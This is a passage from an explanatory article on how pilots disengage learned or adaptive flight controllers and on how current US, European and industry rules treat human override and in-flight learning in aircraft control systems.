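Calls need fixed meanings. "Disengage" should mean that the pilot switches off the controller immediately, without discussion. The pilot should then reply with the mode that is actually active, which the control room can check against its data, as on the NF-15B. The team should also write down in advance who may give the order and which signs require it, because the X-15's control room did not act on the signs it had.

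Airline crews have general guidance but none written for learned controllers. *Flight Control Malfunctions* suggests that crews consider deactivating flight augmentation if the aircraft responds in ways they did not want. On the Embraer 170 and 190, some checklists call for switching from normal to direct mode, which removes functions such as the yaw damper and the compensation for changes in thrust. This is reasonable when direct mode is known to be safe, but switching off a learned controller that is holding a damaged aircraft steady could cause a loss of control.

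A procedure for a learned controller would need to separate these cases. With no sign of damage, the crew could disengage promptly. With signs of damage and enough height, they could first ease off the controls, then check the surface positions and remaining control authority before disengaging. The same guidance describes a control check in which the crew gradually slows the aircraft towards its approach speed to learn how it will handle on landing. A crew could also test the baseline controller during this check, but only if the aircraft seemed stable enough to recover if that controller handled it badly.

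*Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, also written for crews, advises pilots to be ready to fly by hand in every phase of flight and says a disconnection should not by itself create an emergency. With a learned controller, pilots would need to practise more than level flight on a healthy aircraft. The NF-15B's pilots rehearsed disengagement in 3 g turns and rolls, which prepared them for the transient. Simulator training should add damage, so that pilots feel how much worse the aircraft handles without the controller and learn when to leave it on. It should also include some false trips, or pilots may assume the monitor is always right.

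### The rules in 2026

US and European rules for airliners set different requirements depending on the controller's job. A trained agent that flies the aircraft for the pilot resembles an autopilot, while an adaptive controller that shapes the aircraft's response to the stick resembles a stability augmentation system and comes under a different rule.

For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.672* requires a clear warning of any augmentation failure that could become unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The airliner must remain safely controllable after any single failure of the augmentation system. The pilot must be able to counter a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by moving the controls in the normal way. The eCFR rule for large helicopters requires both methods to be available.

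European requirements are similar. EASA drafted its revised autopilot specification, CS 25.1329, to correspond to the US rule, and its CS 25.672 covers augmentation failures. The FAA aligned its 2024 revision with European requirements as far as it could. That revision requires an alert whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes or degrades the aircraft's handling. This requirement would naturally apply to a reversion from a learned controller.

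None of these rules mentions or forbids learning in flight, but a manufacturer would have to show that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely, which engineers find hard to do for software that keeps changing. The current edition of ASTM's standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving the complex function itself safe at the design stage.

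The newer documents on AI mostly concern models that have finished learning. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that a person oversees and whose models stop learning before approval. The agency's first formal AI rule proposal, published in November 2025, builds on that guidance. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which does not. The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked jointly on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for how manufacturers develop machine-learning systems.

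| Rule or document | Human override | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| US and European autopilot rules | Quick disengagement control for each pilot, and no hazard when a pilot overpowers the autopilot | Not mentioned |
| US and European augmentation rules for airliners | Pilot can deactivate the system or counter it with the normal controls | Not mentioned |
| ASTM F3269 | Pilot can serve as a further backup | Possible behind a trusted monitor and backup |
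| EASA's AI guidance and 2025 proposal | A person oversees the system | Outside their scope |
| FAA's AI roadmap | A plan, with no design requirement | A separate problem from fixed models |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard | Depends on the rules for the aircraft | Outside the scope of the first edition |

ASTM's route comes closest to allowing an adaptive controller on a piloted aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a monitor switches to a trusted recovery function. The pilot is the second backup, and can disengage the autopilot or take command of the yoke.

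The accidents and the simulator experiments give reason to doubt the example's assumption that the pilot is always ready to take over. Nagarajan and colleagues leave the special needs of piloted aircraft to later work. A manufacturer that relied on the pilot like this would still have to show regulators how quickly an ordinary crew recognises that both the learned controller and its automatic backup have failed, and whether they can fly the aircraft when they take over.
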